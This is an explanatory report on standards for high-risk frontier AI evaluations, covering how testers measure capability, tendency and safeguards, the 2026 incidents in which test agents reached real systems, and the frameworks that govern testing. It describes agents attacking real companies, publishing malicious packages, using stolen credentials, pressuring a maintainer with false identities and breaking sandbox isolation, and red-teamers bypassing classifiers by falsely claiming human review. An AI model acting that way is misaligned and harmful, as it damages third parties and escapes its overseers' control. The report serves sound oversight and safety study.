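# Standards for High-Risk Evaluations of Frontier AI by Companies, National Institutes and Independent Evaluators

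## What high-risk AI evaluations are and who runs them

An evaluation of an AI model is a test in which testers give the model tasks or questions under fixed conditions, score its output, and draw a conclusion about what it can do or how it is likely to behave. A handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. These companies use evaluation results when deciding whether to release a model and with what protections, and governments use them to anticipate developments in AI.

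Most evaluations endanger nobody. For example, there is little danger in giving a model a few hundred exam questions in an automated evaluation. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, defines an automated evaluation as one in which testers use repeatable methods and score each item without direct human judgement. A second language model often does the marking.

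A high-risk evaluation is a test that could cause harm outside the test because of the model's abilities, reduced safeguards or tools, or because of the test's subject. The usual case is a cyber test, in which testers instruct an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps) to break into a simulated network. If the simulation has any connection to the internet, the agent can attack a real network instead. In the summer of 2026, agents in several such tests reached real systems. Tests in biology and chemistry carry another hazard, because a successful run may give the tester instructions that nobody should publish. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, or AISI) published in October 2024, added that evaluators' work might produce systems more dangerous than the ones they received.

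Containment covers the measures that keep a test's effects inside the test. It usually starts with a sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which a model's actions should have no outside effect. If the model needs an outside service, testers can restrict it to an allowlist of permitted addresses. They can also limit the passwords and access tokens it can use, watch the run, and agree in advance on stop conditions, which are events that end the run immediately. An unsanctioned action is anything an agent does that its operator did not authorise for the task, whether or not it causes damage.

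### Ability, tendency and safeguards

A capability test measures what a model can do at its best. A common format in cyber security is the capture-the-flag task, in which the solver must exploit a deliberately weak system to find a hidden string, the flag. AISI uses this format extensively because software can check for the flag and the tasks can range from simple to long and multi-step. A cyber range is a larger environment that simulates a computer network for practising or measuring whole attacks. One AISI exercise reproduces a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would usually take a skilled human 20 hours. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster by May 2026, according to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express.

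Testers commonly report capability as a pass rate. According to *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, AISI mainly uses "pass@k", the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in *k* separate attempts at each. Pass rates don't measure how the model attempted the tasks, so two models with similar rates may differ in how readily they take disruptive actions or misreport their progress.

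Tendency tests address that gap by measuring what a model does when its instructions leave room for choice. In September 2026, for example, AISI reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others will install) more often than earlier OpenAI models. A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than it would in ordinary use. This can distort the results of tendency tests more than capability scores.

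A safeguard test measures how much effort it takes to get past a developer's protections. These include the model's trained refusals and classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and replies. The testers, usually called a red team, act as attackers. The Indian Express reported that AISI's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from a new version of ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, known as CAISI until autumn 2026). The government testers could bypass early classifiers by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the content. They also built a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks many forbidden requests, which led Anthropic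 to restructure its defences instead of fixing only that vulnerability.

A single run can provide evidence about more than one of these properties. For example, an agent that captures the flag in a cybersecurity exercise by going through someone else's server has shown both an ability and a tendency.

### Why testers switch protections off and supply tools

If a released model refuses a tester's request to write an exploit, the refusal is evidence about the model's safeguards but provides very little evidence about its capabilities. Someone with a working jailbreak or a stolen copy of the model would not be refused. For capability tests, developers therefore often supply a reduced-safeguard model, which has some protections switched off. In 2024, AISI asked for a "helpful only" version of each model, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, and access to fine-tuning, which is further training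 on a chosen set of tasks.

Safeguard tests also benefit from access to models with protections removed. Anthropic gave the two institutes versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so that testers could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defences. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave AISI helpful-only variants and disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts.

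Removing refusals is only part of elicitation, the effort to get a model to show its full capabilities. Testers also rewrite prompts, adjust settings and build scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it browse the internet, manage files or call itself repeatedly. AISI acknowledged in 2024 that it was far from being able to claim that its methods could get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker could.

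Testing an agent too few times can lead evaluators to conclude wrongly that it cannot do a task. This matters because an attacker who can easily retry needs only one success. An agent that succeeds on 5 percent of attempts will fail a single attempt 19 times in 20. If attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − 0.95^*k*, or about 40 percent for ten attempts and 92 percent for fifty. Even an agent with a true success rate of 26 percent will fail ten attempts in a row about 5 percent of the time.

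Results also depend on the computing budget. Models read and write text in small units called tokens, and testers normally cap how many an agent may use. Working with the security company Irregular, AISI found that small caps hide cyber ability (*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*). It later tested frontier models on seven benchmarks with varying budgets. Success rates rose by as much as 25 percent with more computing time, and newer models gained disproportionately, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. A cap that was generous for last year's model will therefore tend to understate this year's by more. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, says in a note on metrics that a raw score is enough where extra spending barely changes it, but that the metric must account for spending where the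 returns are high.

Elicitation can also overstate a model's capabilities if testers tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score. AISI therefore uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

Some abilities are too dangerous to test directly. Evaluators cannot ethically run a trial of large-scale harm, so they use proxies and then have to show that the proxy tracks the real ability. This is a question of validity, or how well a test result supports a claim about the model outside the test. A cyber range with no defenders and no live internet, for example, may be a poor proxy for a company's network. According to an OpenAI (2026) post on outside cyber evaluations, AISI therefore gave agents live internet access in a July 2026 test so that they could download tools and work in conditions closer to a human attacker's. AISI also disabled the model's cyber classifiers. These changes helped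 the measurement, but each removed a barrier between the agent and the outside world.

In 2024, AISI was piloting a tiered scheme in which a concerning result in a quick automated test triggered manual elicitation, and a concerning result there triggered weeks of expert red-teaming. Such a scheme makes sense when staff are scarce, but it also directs the most forceful elicitation at the models most able to do damage.

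### Who runs the tests

Developers test their own models, and only they know in full how those models were made. The Indian Express reported that AISI's researchers do not receive information about how companies train top models.

National AI institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI. The UK's AISI, which then prime minister Rishi Sunak announced in November 2023, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and has no regulatory power. AISI's website lists more than 100 technical staff. DSIT's (2025) budget plan allots it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30. In October 2026 the government promised a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. AISI's director, Beaumont (2025), wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that it had tested more than 30 models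 by December 2025. AISI gets access to models through voluntary arrangements. Beaumont listed a research partnership with Google DeepMind and collaborations with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere under broader memoranda with the UK government, and Microsoft followed in May 2026.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, some on models that were still unreleased. The notice announced voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that support testing in classified environments. It added that developers frequently provide models with reduced or removed safeguards. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google,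 Microsoft, and xAI* reported that agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI dated from August 2024 and that the centre had since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

CAISI, the American centre, is much smaller than Britain's AISI. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. At the hearing FedScoop covered, the sponsor of a House bill that would raise the sum to $20 million said CAISI needed closer to $100 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the 2026 figure at about $15 million by counting half of a two-year government loan, and reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff. At that ratio, CAISI would have a few dozen people.

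The two tallies are hard to compare because AISI counts models, CAISI counts evaluations, and the counts are from different dates. Neither tally shows how many of the tests were high-risk.

Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, along with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, the Republic of Korea and Singapore. The ten members founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In July 2026 they completed their first joint guidance, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), which covers automated evaluations and is meant largely for outside testers.

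Independent evaluators are separate from both developers and government. METR is a nonprofit best known for estimating the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Apollo Research concentrates on deceptive behaviour in models, and Transluce builds tools for examining what AI systems do and why. Irregular runs capture-the-flag tests of OpenAI's models. The developer sets each group's access level, a defined package of model access, information and time. At the fullest level, an embedded assessor works inside the company with access to internal models, data and staff. Companies can limit evaluators' access or do without their evaluations altogether (Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026).

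### Why anyone wants outside testing

Outside evaluators can find security flaws that developers miss. In July 2025, CAISI's team examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and found two flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker. The team then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent itself. The combined attack worked about half the time, and it would have let an intruder control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This account comes from OpenAI, which chooses which findings to publish, but the company had little reason to invent a flaw in its own product.

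Governments also have knowledge that companies lack. Anthropic says government officials may judge specific attacks better than its own staff in cyber security, intelligence analysis and threat modelling. Some of that knowledge is classified, which is one reason a private evaluator cannot simply take over an institute's role.

Outside evaluation can also add credibility. Sunak told The New York Times that companies should not "mark their own homework". AISI took a more modest position in 2024, arguing that the science was too immature for outside testers to certify a system as safe, but that they could check a company's claims without a conflict of interest. That benefit depends on whether the testers are really independent and whether anyone sees the results. AISI keeps much of its research private. Transformer reported that the US administration stopped CAISSI from publishing its model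 assessments in June 2026. By November, the Associated Press reported, White House officials had asked the centre's staff to report to them informally.

### OpenAI's undertaking of August 2026

On 4 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had gone beyond the intended limits of tests at AISI and at Irregular. In the same post, it promised to convene national institutes, independent evaluators, other AI laboratories and other groups within weeks to strengthen shared practices for high-risk evaluations. It said it wanted to "preserve the value of rigorous independent evaluation" while testing practices kept pace with more capable models. It also promised to review how it works with outside testers, including how it identifies higher-risk evaluations, weighs requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and sets expectations for isolation, credentials, monitoring, stop conditions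 and incident reports.

OpenAI did not define a high-risk evaluation or say who makes the final decision when a tester and a developer disagree. Several items on its list also conflict with what testers have asked for. Cutting off internet access removes the tools a real attacker would use, and leaving classifiers on means that a capability test measures safeguards instead. AISI has argued since 2024 that evaluators need guarantees against logging to protect the integrity of their tests, but a developer that monitors a run closely enough to stop it will also see much of how the test works.

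## How test agents reached real systems in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI agents had, during tests, acted against computer systems whose owners were not involved. In an environment built by the testing company Irregular, the companies involved believed an internet connection was closed when it was open. At AISI, the testers had deliberately opened an internet connection. Inside OpenAI, agents broke through the company's isolation measures.

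Most of what the public knows comes from the organisations that ran or commissioned the tests. Both Anthropic and AISI have asked METR for an independent review.

### The Irregular environment

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched the records of its own cyber evaluations for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 runs in which one of its Claude models could have obtained internet access. In six of these runs, a model gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations.

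All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises in environments that Irregular had built. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines had a live connection. Anthropic attributed the connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular and said that neither company had known about it. Anthropic also had not told the models which systems were off limits. The models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that accompany released versions, but they kept their ordinary safety training.

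The six runs make up three incidents:

- Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack a fictional company whose name matched a real website's domain. In four runs it attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic considered this the most serious impact of the three.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. Fifteen outside systems installed it before PyPI removed it, in less than an hour. Anthropic believes that all fifteen belonged to security companies that scan new packages, but the model used credentials from one of them to enter that company's database.
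- An internal research model lost its assigned target when the environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. It went looking for the target and broke into another company's system, then recognised that the company was real and stopped.

Nobody noticed any of this at the time, though the earliest of the six runs dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all cyber evaluations that day, and had found the three incidents by the next day. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. By 30 July it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion itself. Runs of this kind lasted about 10 to 34 hours, long enough for a person or program watching live to step in. Anthropic acknowledged that either it or Irregular could have checked the connection beforehand, watched the logs in real time or read the transcripts more thoroughly.

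In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that its July search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software stopped the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times. It also broke into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's personal information. The session ended only when the model's token budget ran out.

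Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cyber security. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million, which a Claude model reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring about serious cases, but it does not rule out milder ones, and the July search had also looked complete when Anthropic published it.

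### Other companies' disclosures, and whether there was one fault

Irregular tests models for several competing developers. On 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic, it notified OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the public internet from its environment. The circumstances closely resemble those of the Opus 4.7 runs. The models were told they had no internet access, the fictional target's name matched a real domain, and a model exploited the real website. OpenAI published its account on 4 August, before Irregular had finished its audit.

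According to the news site The Record, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all said that their models had reached the public internet during Irregular's tests, and all blamed some form of misconfiguration. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reported that Irregular's website lists Google as a customer. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* counts Google, along with China's Moonshot AI, among the companies that have disclosed undesired behaviour by agents. Neither fact shows that a Google model reached a real system through Irregular's environment.

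Irregular said in *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, that every disclosure after 30 July referred to the issue its customer had reported that day. The company said that the issue came from a single evaluation scenario and that it had fixed the issue before the first disclosure. ITPro reported that an Irregular spokesperson had already told BBC News the same about Meta's case.

The statement fits some of the evidence. OpenAI's case and the Opus 4.7 runs both involved a fictional name that turned out to belong to a real domain, and Irregular says they came from the same test. But Anthropic reported that its first three incidents each involved a different scenario, and that the fourth came from another challenge in the same environment. The internet connection also varied. The Opus 4.7 runs had direct access, whereas the research model and the early Opus 4.6 got online through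 the machines they had to attack. Correcting one scenario or company name would therefore have left other routes to real systems open.

In all the Irregular cases, the supplier's environments seem to have had internet connections that its customers did not know about, and nobody checked them. This is arguably worse than a single faulty scenario, because a developer that relies on a supplier's word is exposed in every test the supplier runs. Irregular published its statement before Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident, so it may not have known of that one, but it did know about the first three. The Record noted that the statement did not say how many incidents had occurred in total, so outsiders cannot check the claim across all of Irregular's customers.

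Irregular's account also helps explain why the fault went unnoticed. The company typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations or more. It checks invented company names against real ones, but it missed this domain because few people knew of it. It says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Ordinary security software also raises alarms about the agents' legitimate work, because they are supposed to be attacking something.

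### AISI's cyber range

AISI's incident took place between 25 and 28 July, during an evaluation comparing an existing cyber range with a new one. The institute ran seven models a total of 122 times. According to AISI's *Incident Report* of 4 August, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

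AISI had deliberately allowed open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. It described both choices as common practice in frontier evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber testing at the time but no longer is. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations.

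OpenAI reported that the prompt identified the simulated networks the agents could attack and listed several systems as out of scope. The prompt included no rules for using the internet connection. AISI had assumed that models with alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developer intends, would not need such rules.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a public open-source project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it said that some actions had a limited effect outside the test. It also said that several attempts came close to succeeding and that stopping them depended on human vigilance.

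On the morning of 28 July, general monitoring alerted AISI's security team to unusual data leaving a test machine. The evaluation staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. Detection took up to three days, compared with months in the Irregular cases. But the monitoring was not designed to follow the evaluation, and it caught the activity only after it had happened. OpenAI says AISI told it on 3 August, six days after the alert, that its model was involved.

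The agents did not escape AISI's sandbox or attack the institute's own systems. But because the sandbox had an open internet connection, it did little to protect anyone else from them.

AISI's rate of ten runs in 122, about 8 percent, is not comparable with Irregular's much lower rate, because it comes from one difficult task in which every agent had internet access. The ten runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol reused a credential that another company's agent had left in public. AISI traced most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by a single agent, so the total reflects how far that activity went more than how often a fresh run would go wrong.

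AISI's August report listed several contributing causes:

- The agents pursued the goal persistently and explored routes that their operators had not intended.
- The task was hard, and in some runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it had no solution within the permitted scope.
- Internet access was open, and AISI had no monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran.
- Nobody had told the agents not to exploit the open connection or to avoid deceiving people.

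The institute qualified the second point, because in some runs the agent behaved this way even though it had the information to solve the task as intended. On the third point, the institute admitted that it had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

AISI announced changes to its test security on 1 October. On 23 October it published a second analysis, focused on the model. In it, AISI (2026) said that alignment failures had contributed to the incident, and that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

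### OpenAI's internal test and Hugging Face

The Hugging Face incident began in OpenAI's cyber evaluations. OpenAI attributes it mainly to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards. The models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure, and from there reached the internet and outside systems. According to Anthropic's July post, one of those vulnerabilities was previously unknown.

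The Record draws the same distinction, calling the OpenAI case a genuine sandbox escape, unlike the cases at Irregular. Checking that the internet connection was closed would have caught the fault at Irregular, but the same check at OpenAI could have found nothing wrong. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company established only on 20 July that its own agents were the likely source.

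| Case | Who ran the environment | Internet access | What the agents were told | Who noticed, and how long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, January to July 2026 (four incidents, seven runs) | Irregular, for Anthropic | Unintended but open | No internet access; no limits on where to look | Anthropic, in reviews in July and August; up to about seven months |
| OpenAI's models (disclosed 4 August) | Irregular, for OpenAI | Unintended but open | No internet access | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July |
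| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 25–28 July | AISI | Deliberately open | Which networks to attack and which systems to avoid; no rule on internet use | AISI's security team; up to three days |
| OpenAI's internal research model and others, July | OpenAI | Blocked, until the agents broke through | Not covered in OpenAI's summary | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July |

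### Separating the causes

Most of what went wrong at Irregular came from operational error. Nobody chose to connect the agents to the internet or to target a real company. There were smaller errors elsewhere, such as the misconfigured prompt at AISI and the broken exit command in Anthropic's software. Better checks could have caught all of these without making the tests less realistic.

AISI had deliberately configured the open connection, so no check would have flagged it. The failure was that nobody had reconsidered a decision that had been reasonable for weaker models. AISI and Anthropic also deliberately switched off classifiers in their tests. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in its first three incidents, but leaving them on would have defeated the purpose of a capability test.

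Only OpenAI's internal test involved broken isolation. The company had built a barrier, but it was too weak to contain the models.

Model behaviour was a factor in every case, since an open connection does nothing until an agent uses it. That behaviour also depends partly on the quality of the task. In six of Anthropic's seven runs, the agent had failed to reach or defeat its intended target before it turned to a real one. The misconfigured prompts at AISI had a similar effect. An agent with no legitimate way to succeed seems more likely to look for an illegitimate one. Anthropic concedes that it had never tested its models on a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no intended solution within its scope.

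### Was the environment or the model at fault?

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It argued that a capture-the-flag exercise tells a model to break into things, and that the models had been told there was no internet access. Good cyber ranges also contain realistic details, so a realistic target is weak evidence that something is wrong. A model could therefore reasonably conclude that whatever it found was part of the exercise. The early Opus 4.6, which kept trying to stop but could not, fits this explanation best.

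Irregular argued that the incident involving the real domain revealed nothing notable about any particular model's capabilities or behaviour, because the site was poorly secured and most frontier models could easily exploit it. This is persuasive about capability but much less so about behaviour. The site's poor security explains how a model could break in, but not why it did when, by Irregular's own account, the vast majority of runs in the same environment stayed inside the simulation.

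The models' own behaviour is also direct evidence against them. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real and carried on, apparently assuming that the organisers had included it. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package would be a real attack if the internet were real, then persuaded itself that the internet was not real. Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of each action from that run, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled what it saw as real in about 1 percent of its actions. It could evidently recognise the signs, but during the task it mostly explained them away or ignored them.

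By September, Anthropic had changed its verdict. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. It now found two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which it is willing to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly went ahead anyway. Anthropic concluded that a configuration error was the immediate cause, and that it exposed misaligned behaviour the company's own pre-release testing had failed to find.

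This revision deserves more weight than the July verdict because it rests on more analysis and is less flattering to Anthropic, which made it. Anthropic also identified a training decision that probably contributed to the biased reasoning. It had built some training tasks that rewarded a model for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle, but left them out of the final version of Mythos 5. At the time, it had doubts about the tasks' quality, and its employees found the version without them more usable. Anthropic now calls the omission a mistake, although it has not found a single root cause.

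AISI's results also tentatively suggest that the behavior depended on the model. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, while the other five models took none in the remaining 44, although all seven had the same internet access. But weaker models may not have got far enough to take such actions, and the runs influenced one another. Anthropic's October analysis avoids that influence by starting different models from the same point in the transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of those replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models.

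In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt AISI's evaluation as a simulation. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but they found similar results in models from other providers. Mythos 5 often attacked even when, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as evidence of an alignment failure even when the model reasons that everything is simulated. Otherwise, an agent's attack would be excused whenever it convinced itself that it was in a simulation.

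The right response to an incident depends on what was at fault. If it was only the environment, the tester can repair it and run the test again. If the model was also at fault, the incident is a finding about the model, and the developer has to consider it when deciding on release and further training. Anthropic still believes that its four incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. That is little reassurance about the Hugging Face case, where the agents broke through isolation that was in place.

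## What current frameworks require of high-risk evaluations

Several laws, codes and agreements already covered the testing of frontier AI when the incidents of 2026 became known. Most were voluntary. These frameworks focused on getting dangerous models tested and included much less about the harm a test might do to third parties. Five points matter for a high-risk evaluation: whether external evaluators test the model, what access they get, how evaluators must contain the test, who must be told about an incident and how soon, and how independent the evaluators have to be.

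### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on companies that provide general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most advanced models on the market, whose failure or misuse could cause large-scale damage. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). A company can meet the obligations by signing and following the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

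The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the chapter, according to their statement accompanying *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's web edition of the text. They also warned that the computing threshold could capture hundreds of models within a few years.

The Code goes further on outside testing than any American federal instrument. Before a company puts a model on the market, it must carry out a full risk assessment that includes tests by independent external evaluators. A company can skip outside testing if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed. It can also do so if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

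These rules apply to the full assessment. While a model is in development, the company also runs "lighter-touch" evaluations, which do not have to meet the same standards. Several models in the 2026 incidents were unfinished or internal, including OpenAI's research model and the early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so the Code's detailed testing rules may not have applied to those runs.

The Code requires that evaluators get "adequate" access. It gives examples but doesn't define "adequate", and researchers have since proposed fixed access levels to fill the gap. Where "appropriate", which the Code defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose, evaluators should get the model's written reasoning, some of its internal calculations, and the version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only model. They also need enough computing power to repeat long runs and enough time, which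 the Code suggests is at least 20 business days for most risks and methods.

Companies must also match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model. For a cyber test, that means giving the agent roughly what a competent attacker would give it. These clauses make a test more informative but also more dangerous, and the Code gives much less guidance on containment.

The Code lists sandboxes among its measures against insider threats, a category that includes models acting against their own developer. The stated purpose of the sandboxes is to reduce the risk of self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of secure storage. That purpose does not cover an agent that breaks into a third party's database without copying its weights. The Code also calls for security measures when companies give evaluators deeper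 access, but the risk it names is again to the security of the model.

Some of the general security measures could still help. Companies must install intrusion detection tools on all their networks and devices and have a security team respond to the alerts, or take other measures that achieve the same objectives. These requirements don't cover a supplier's network unless the company chooses to include it.

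One clause could even make monitoring harder, because it bars a company from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of an external evaluator's runs without the evaluator's express permission. AISI has wanted this kind of guarantee against logging since 2024, but the clause also means that a developer needs consent to keep the kind of record that Anthropic searched in July.

The Code is more specific about incident notice. Once a company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved in a serious incident, it must send the EU's AI Office a first report within a fixed time:

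- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the exfiltration of weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for breaches of fundamental rights obligations

The first report covers dates, victims, the chain of events and the company's response. The company must update it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then send a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days.

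If the five-day limit applied to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's deadline would have been 25 July, because it traced the attack to its agents on 20 July. For AISI's incident, the five days would have started only on 3 August, when OpenAI says AISI told it about the incident. The Code sets no deadline for evaluators to tell the developer, and only requires companies to make it easier for third parties to report. The five-day limit is also little help with incidents that nobody notices, such as the one at Irregular that went undetected for about seven months.

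The Code's requirements are even weaker for near misses, which it defines as situations where a serious incident could have happened but did not. Mythos 5's failed attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project seems to fit this definition. Companies may have to reassess their safety framework after a near miss, and they include data on near misses when they report a related serious incident. But a near miss alone does not trigger a report with a deadline.

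Finally, an "independent external" evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and must be free from its control in reaching conclusions. The Code mentions contractual safeguards and conflict-of-interest policies as ways to secure this. It doesn't explain whether a testing firm that earns much of its income from one developer is financially dependent on it, which is an important question for a commercial evaluator such as Irregular.

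### The American executive order and its secret test

US President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. The order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build a classified benchmark (a standard set of tests) for advanced cyber abilities. As McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains, the agencies also had to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework for developers. The framework was due by 1 August, according to Latham & Watkins' *President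 Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026).

Developers of covered models are then asked to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government cannot require this access, and Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to require a licence or advance clearance for a model.

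Semafor reported that the White House discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but does not plan to publish its details. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it sets rules for isolating tests or reporting accidents, though the two companies may know.

Critics object to the secrecy. Semafor's columnist, Reed, summarised their case: governments do not approve medicines or test cars by secret methods, and a secret process gives the public little reason to trust the result. He answered that the government has no mature test to hide. Aviation took decades to become safe, and nobody yet expects to certify a model as safe. In his view, early access mainly gives the government a head start on new offensive and defensive cyber abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway.

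The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both helps to set the standard and makes the final decision on whether a model meets it, with no outside expert in a position to catch an error. It adds that the order gives no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. It accepts that the benchmark should stay classified, and proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, whose income does not depend on AI developers.

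The federation's objection seems stronger, because Reed's reply doesn't refute it. It makes sense to hide the questions in a cyber benchmark, since developers could train on them and attackers could learn from them. Neither reason applies to rules about how a tester isolates a network or how soon a victim is told about an intrusion. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's AI safety institute has similarly argued that evaluators should be open about purpose and method but withhold sensitive material such as cyber datasets and jailbreaks.

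The order directs the attorney general to prioritise enforcing existing criminal law against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer without authorisation. This may deter deliberate attackers, but it is less clear what it means for a tester whose agent breaks into a real company that the tester believes is fictional.

CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers work alongside the order. The classified environments these agreements support may be well isolated, but such environments are usually built to keep secrets in. Whether they also keep an agent from reaching outside systems depends on how the testers have connected them.

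### Company frameworks

Developers have also written rules for themselves, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These documents usually describe how the company looks for catastrophic risks, which model abilities would require stronger protections, and who decides.

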